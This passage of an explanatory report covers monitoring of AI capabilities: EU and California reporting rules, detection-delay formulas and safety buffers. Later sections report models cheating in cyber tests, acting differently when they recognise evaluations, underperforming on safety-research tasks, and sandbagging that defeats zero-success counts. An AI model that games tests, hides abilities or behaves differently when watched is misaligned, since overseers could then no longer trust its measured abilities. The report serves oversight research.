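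Developers send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of a model's inputs and outputs with each set of evaluation results. Five examples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check a count. In AISI's cyber tests, 7.8% to 14.1% of a model's runs contained an attempt to cheat. At those rates, five random runs would have a 33% to 53% chance of including at least one attempt. At the lower rate, the AI Office would need 37 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code allows it to request more than five examples.

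The public gets only a summary of high-level results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code also requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. An outside monitor with this access could publish its own counts.

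According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't demand information, gain access to models or order recalls until a year later. Some company policies, such as Anthropic's plan for regular Risk Reports, already resemble the Code's timetable. But companies don't have to publish each lighter evaluation, so outsiders can't tell from the public summaries how many took place.

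### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a qualified alert. Under *Article 90*, the panel may do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on the most advanced models. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel. At least a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members, must support an alert, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, part of a 2025 Commission regulation.

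A qualified alert must name a contact at the company and give the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the board that represents the member states, the Commission may then investigate, but the EU AI Act doesn't require it to. The article sets no numerical threshold. A monitor's count could be part of the evidence, but crossing the monitor's alert threshold wouldn't automatically lead to a qualified alert.

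### California's summaries and incident totals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law covers internal use because a model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if it evades the controls on its work inside the company. Developers must send the summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule and inform the office in writing.

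This duty covers assessments the developer has made but doesn't require any tests, so a company could send four summaries a year based on the same old results. The law does require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which indirectly binds them to any regular tests they promise in it. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't use them to follow a model's progress.

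Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. These totals can show whether reported harm is becoming more common, but they also rise when companies get better at noticing incidents. They can't replace capability tests, because a model may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses it.

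Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, describe California as still beginning implementation. They list several open choices, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. They also say that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Without that, the office has little means of checking a developer's summary.

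## What category counts reveal and how late an alarm comes

Anyone who relies on a monitor's result, whether a regulator or a customer, needs to know which changes the monitor could have detected and how soon. The monitors covered so far differ widely on both.

| Monitor | What it tests | Interval | Sample | Alert rule | Who gets the result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarginLab's tracker | Whether Claude Code still passes programming tasks | Daily | 50 trials | Change of about 14 points in a day or 5 in a week | Anyone | None fixed |
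| Log-probability tracking | Whether an endpoint still gives its first token the same probabilities | Hourly | 24 replies against the previous 24 | Large shift, at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average | The tester | Rerun the capability probes (proposed) |
| Stability Monitor | Whether an endpoint's short answers have changed | Every few hours | 800 requests | Accumulated evidence crosses a line | Users of the service | Ask the provider |
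| Google's early warning evaluations | Dangerous abilities | Before a new frontier model's release, with simpler checks later | 12 hard cyber challenges in 2025, 10–200 trials at each | Unpublished | Google, with a public summary | More tests, faster work on safeguards |
| AISI's cyber tests | Attacks on simulated systems | When a leading model appears | 95 short tasks, usually five attempts each, and about ten attempts per range | None published | UK government and the public | None fixed |
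| FrontierMath Erdős | Unsolved mathematics problems | When Epoch tests a new model | 68 problems, one attempt each | A proof that passes the Lean check | Anyone | Extra attempts with larger budgets |
| Lighter evaluations under the EU Code | Dangerous abilities | At triggers the company chooses | The company chooses | "Cause for concern", without a number | The company, later the AI Office | Closer study or a new full assessment |

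MarginLab mainly tests for losses, the two change detectors test for any change, and the other four test for new abilities. None can do all three. If a model solves only 2 of 68 open problems, Epoch's count can fall by at most two, so it could hardly show that the model had become worse.

Log-probability tracking, which runs hourly, has the strictest rule in the table, although a false alarm leads only to an extra run of the probes. The three monitors of dangerous abilities, where a missed alarm would do the most harm, have no published numerical rule.

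### Gains and losses that cancel out

Suppose a monitor tests a model once per run on each of 50 routine tasks and 50 hard ones. In one run the model passes 45 routine tasks and no hard ones. In the next it passes 40 routine tasks and 5 hard ones. The total is 45 of 100 both times, but a customer who uses the model for routine work now sees twice as many failures, and a tester watching for new abilities sees the first five successes on hard tasks.

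The two changes are equally large, but the one on the hard tasks is stronger evidence that the model has changed. If the model's true pass rate on routine tasks is 90%, two runs will differ by five or more about 13% of the time even when the model stays the same. If nothing had changed on the hard tasks, all five successes would fall in the second run only about 3% of the time. The tester should rerun the routine tasks before drawing any conclusion, and should read the transcripts of the hard ones straight away.

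A total can hide the gain even when no loss cancels it. If the routine count had stayed at 45, the total would have risen from 45 to 50, and chance variation in the routine tasks alone could cause a rise of that size. A tester who watches only the total would probably ignore it.

### Too few tasks or too many categories

The count for a single category can mislead in the same way. Suppose the 50 hard trials are ten tasks with five trials each. Five successes could mean that the model solved one task all five times, perhaps because that task is easy or has a loophole. They could also mean that it solved five tasks once each and is beginning to succeed across the category.

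If all ten tasks were equally hard for the model, the successes would come from four or five different tasks 87% of the time. They would all come from one task about once in 212,000 runs. Repeats of one task are weak evidence about its category, so a report should give the number of different tasks solved next to the number of successes.

Narrower categories would separate easy tasks from hard ones, but they leave fewer trials in each. The table divides 100 trials equally.

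| Categories | Trials in each | Highest pass rate compatible with zero successes (95% bound) | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 2 | 50 | 6% | 92% |
| 5 | 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 10 | 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 5 | 45% | 23% |

With 20 categories, a model that succeeds almost half the time in one of them could still score zero there.

Narrow categories can also hide a broad gain. If a model that used to fail every hard task passes one trial in each of five categories, the five successes together are good evidence of improvement, but a single success in any one category is not. A tester can catch this by also counting successes across all categories on hard tasks only. The tester has to choose both groupings before the run, because someone who groups results afterwards can nearly always find a cluster.

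### The highest level that any test detects

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically how far test results lag behind an AI model's true ability. They place abilities on one scale of increasing danger. The AI model has a true level $y_t$, which rises over time, and it fails every test above that level. A test at or below $y_t$ may detect the ability or miss it. The estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level that any test detects, so it can fall short of the true level but never exceed it.

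How often the tests succeed depends on their sensitivity $r(u)$, the rate at which tests at level $u$ reveal an ability that the model has. For the estimate to be no higher than some level $y$, every test between $y$ and $y_t$ must miss. In a small step $du$, the tests miss with probability $1 - r(u)\,du$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives

$$P(\hat y \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

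If the sensitivity is a constant $r$, the integral is just $r$ times the distance. Once the model has crossed a threshold and progressed a further distance $d$, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is

$$1-e^{-rd}.$$

The average gap between the true level and the estimate starts at zero and grows towards $1/r$. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but they define it as the estimate minus the true level, which makes it negative.)

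This example measures progress in doublings of task length. Suppose a suite has $m$ independent probes for each doubling, and each has a chance $q$ of revealing an ability that the model has. The probability that they all miss it is $(1-q)^m$, so $r = -m\ln(1-q)$. Four probes with a 40% chance each give an $r$ of about 2. The table assumes that task length doubles every four months, which is close to METR's and AISI's recent estimates for software and cyber tasks.

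| Sensitivity $r$ per doubling | Detected after one doubling | Detected after two | Average delay | Delay for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% | 8 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 4 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 86% | 98% | 2 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 98% | over 99.9% | 1 month | 3 months |

These delays assume that the suite stays equally sensitive well beyond the threshold. Bova and colleagues compare two suites, one four times as sensitive as the other, on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. With constant sensitivity, the weaker suite misses the crossing just under 10% of the time. When they cut both suites' sensitivity to 0.1 at level 6 and above, the weaker suite misses it 40% of the time and the stronger one 10%. AISI's short cyber tasks also lose sensitivity at higher levels, since only six of them take an expert eight hours or more.

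Putting all the hard tests beyond the threshold also works badly, because it delays detection and leaves no record of the model's progress toward the threshold. Developers and governments may then be unprepared when the alarm comes. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the model's current level and much harder ones.

In the main version of the formula, a test that has missed an ability keeps missing it, and the tests get another chance to detect it only when the model improves further. Real monitors run new trials each time, so they can catch a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts even if it does not improve. The formula therefore overstates the delay when failures are random. It is more realistic when failures have a lasting cause, such as a harness that lacks the right tool.

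### How large the safety buffer has to be

Even a perfect set of tests can't detect a change until somebody runs it. If the length of the tasks a model can do doubles every $D$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{T/D}$ in $T$ months. With a doubling time of four months, the factor is about 1.7 between quarterly runs and 2.8 between half-yearly ones. A model that could do four-hour tasks at one run could do tasks of almost seven hours a quarter later, or more than eleven hours after half a year.

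The developer then needs time to prepare safeguards. Let $A$ be the task length at the alert threshold, $L$ the length at the capability threshold and $s$ the number of months that preparation takes. For a 95% chance of detection, $e^{-rd}$ has to fall to 5%, which takes about $3/r$ doublings. The next run may come up to $T$ months later, and the safeguards are ready $s$ months after that. In those $T+s$ months, task length doubles $(T+s)/D$ more times, so the buffer must satisfy

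$$\log_2\frac{L}{A} \ge \frac{3}{r} + \frac{T+s}{D}.$$

With $r=2$, quarterly runs, three months of preparation and a doubling time of four months, the right side is $1.5+1.5=3$ doublings, so the capability threshold must be eight times the alert threshold. If 16-hour attacks are the danger, the alert has to go off at two hours. The next table gives the buffer for other schedules, with the same preparation and doubling times.

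| Sensitivity $r$ | Monthly runs | Quarterly runs | Half-yearly runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 38-fold |
| 2 | 5.7-fold | 8-fold | 13-fold |
| 4 | 3.4-fold | 4.8-fold | 8-fold |

A half-yearly monitor with a sensitivity of 4 needs the same buffer as a quarterly monitor with a sensitivity of 2. If the tests are weak, improving them helps more than running them more often. Raising the sensitivity $r$ from 1 to 2 cuts the needed buffer by 1.5 doublings, or six months, whereas moving from half-yearly to monthly runs cuts it by five months.

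The sixfold buffer in Google's 2024 framework covered only the growth between tests. Google assumed that the tests would detect the ability and planned to pause if its safeguards were not ready. A developer that does not intend to pause has to include all three delays in its buffer.

The buffer also depends on the doubling time, which is uncertain. When AISI revised its estimate from 8 months to 4.7, the buffer for quarterly runs with $r=2$ rose from 4.8-fold to 6.9-fold. A tester using the older estimate would have had to lower the alert threshold by about 30%. Governments and companies that rely on published results need an even larger buffer because publication adds a delay. AISI's report on Zero Energy came almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release began, and in three months task length grows by another factor of 1.7.

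A large buffer can also make an alert less useful. At four months per doubling, crossing an eightfold buffer takes a year, and the alert may stay on for most of that time. Staff may stop taking it seriously, and later models cannot trigger it again, as happened with Google's cyber alert. Several alert thresholds would work better. Crossing the lowest could lead to more frequent tests, the next could start work on safeguards, and the highest could require the developer to have them in place.

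### Abilities that do not arrive in order

All of this assumes that abilities arrive in a fixed order, milder ones before more dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) dispute this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A single improvement may produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time. In that case $L$ equals $A$, and no testing schedule can give an early warning.

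A better harness can suddenly raise a model's score. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in one benchmark. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A safety margin that assumes steady monthly progress offers little protection against such a jump.

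Testers can partly check the order from their own records. On a properly ordered scale, a model that solves a hard probe also solves the easier ones, apart from occasional slips. Google's AI co-mathematician solved three Tier 4 problems that no AI had solved before but missed two that other systems had solved. The mismatch is much larger in cyber security, where Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 100% on two kinds of attack and 52% on evading defenders. An estimate based on the highest level detected would place Astra at the level of its strongest skill.

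Bova and colleagues do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly in practice. They note that real tests can pass a model wrongly, and one wrong pass at a high level is enough to raise the estimate. They also suggest extending their model to several related scales, since the greatest risks come from combinations of abilities.

For now, it makes sense to apply the formula to one skill at a time, where task length gives a plausible order. If an attack needs several skills, the tester should pay most attention to the weakest one. For Astra that would be evasion, because its success in breaking in matters less if defenders notice. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may pick up a missing skill from information it encounters during the task, without new training.

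### Models that recognise tests

The formulas also assume that a model tries equally hard in every test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

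GPT-5.2 did even better with a different set of transcripts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations, which corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.97. Its written reasoning suggested that it recognized the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Li and colleagues' real transcripts included many programming sessions, which probably look more like tests than ordinary chats do.

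A model that can recognise a test when asked may still not consider that it is being tested while it works. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise it "metagaming", and found that this became more common during training meant to improve capabilities. Williams and colleagues found metagaming in 29% of GPT-5.2's runs on SWE-Bench and in 0.12% of real conversations. MarginLab's tasks come from an extension of SWE-Bench, so models may recognise them just as easily.

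Newer models recognise tests more often, so a change in recognition between versions could look like a change in ability. The trend would be unaffected if recognition lowered every model's score by the same amount.

The effect can go in either direction. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions of the coding agent Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

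The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match tests with real sessions, and that they had only six models. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. Such a test can still be useful for ranking models, even if its pass rate poorly predicts what users will see.

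peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which the only change was to tell the model, in one added sentence, that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. On a task designed to tempt the model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task. If a checker passed every cheating attempt, the added sentence could lower Fable 5.2's pass rate by up to 27 points and hardly affect Fable 5.1's.

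Developers more readily report how often models notice tests than how much this affects the results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of the size or direction of the effect. A tester monitoring capabilities could measure the effect by running the same probes in an obvious test setting and in a realistic one.

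OpenAI made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra, presenting matched coding tasks as either safety research or capabilities work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do worse. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly.

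The motive does not affect the count. If a model lost the same share of its successes on dangerous-capability probes, a sensitivity of 2 would fall to roughly 1.25, and the delay for a 95% chance of detection would increase from 6 months to almost 10.

### Zero successes from a model that may hold back

Suppose a model could succeed in a share $p$ of trials but holds back at random in a share $h$ of them. The tester then sees a pass rate of $p(1-h)$. After $n$ failures and no success, the 95% upper bound is about $3/n$ for this visible rate, so for the true rate it is

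$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-h)}.$$

With 150 failures, the bound is 2% if the model always tries, 4% if it holds back in half the trials and 20% if it holds back in nine out of ten. If it holds back in 98% of trials, the bound reaches 100% and the tester learns nothing from the 150 failures. A larger sample helps only if the tester has some idea of how often the model holds back ($h$), and no sample is large enough if it holds back every time.

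Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect from test results. A score far below chance on a multiple-choice test indicates that a model can identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. With 50 questions and four options each, guessing gives five or fewer correct answers only 0.7% of the time. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. Checking for below-chance scores also does not work for probes such as writing a proof or breaking into a network, because guessing already scores about zero.

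A monitor's record may also help show whether a model is underperforming on purpose. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a series of scores and a danger threshold to distinguish deliberate underperformance from inability. A pass rate that rises for months and then stays just below the alert threshold would deserve investigation, though the remaining probes may be much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded exercise by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic in which testers could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from ordinary ones.

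Small declines are especially hard to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and did slightly worse on some biology tests. He worries that the model may have underperformed deliberately, but chance or stronger refusals could also explain a small drop.

There is some evidence that today's models do not hide dangerous abilities in every category. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which a model hiding its cyber skills would not have done. It could still hide abilities in another category.

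How much reassurance a count of zero provides also depends on the type of danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse, provided the testers are better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. If AISI's experts can't bring out a dangerous ability with full access and a large budget, an amateur is unlikely to do better. That argument does not cover a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester brought out.

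More realistic tests would make a count of zero more informative. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as of real ones. Agents are harder to simulate, because inconsistencies in the invented tool responses can reveal the simulation.

Conversations with ordinary users also provide very large samples. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. These rates apply to what users normally ask for. Very few users ask a model to take over a company network,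 so even a million conversations without such an attack are weak evidence that the model could not carry one out.
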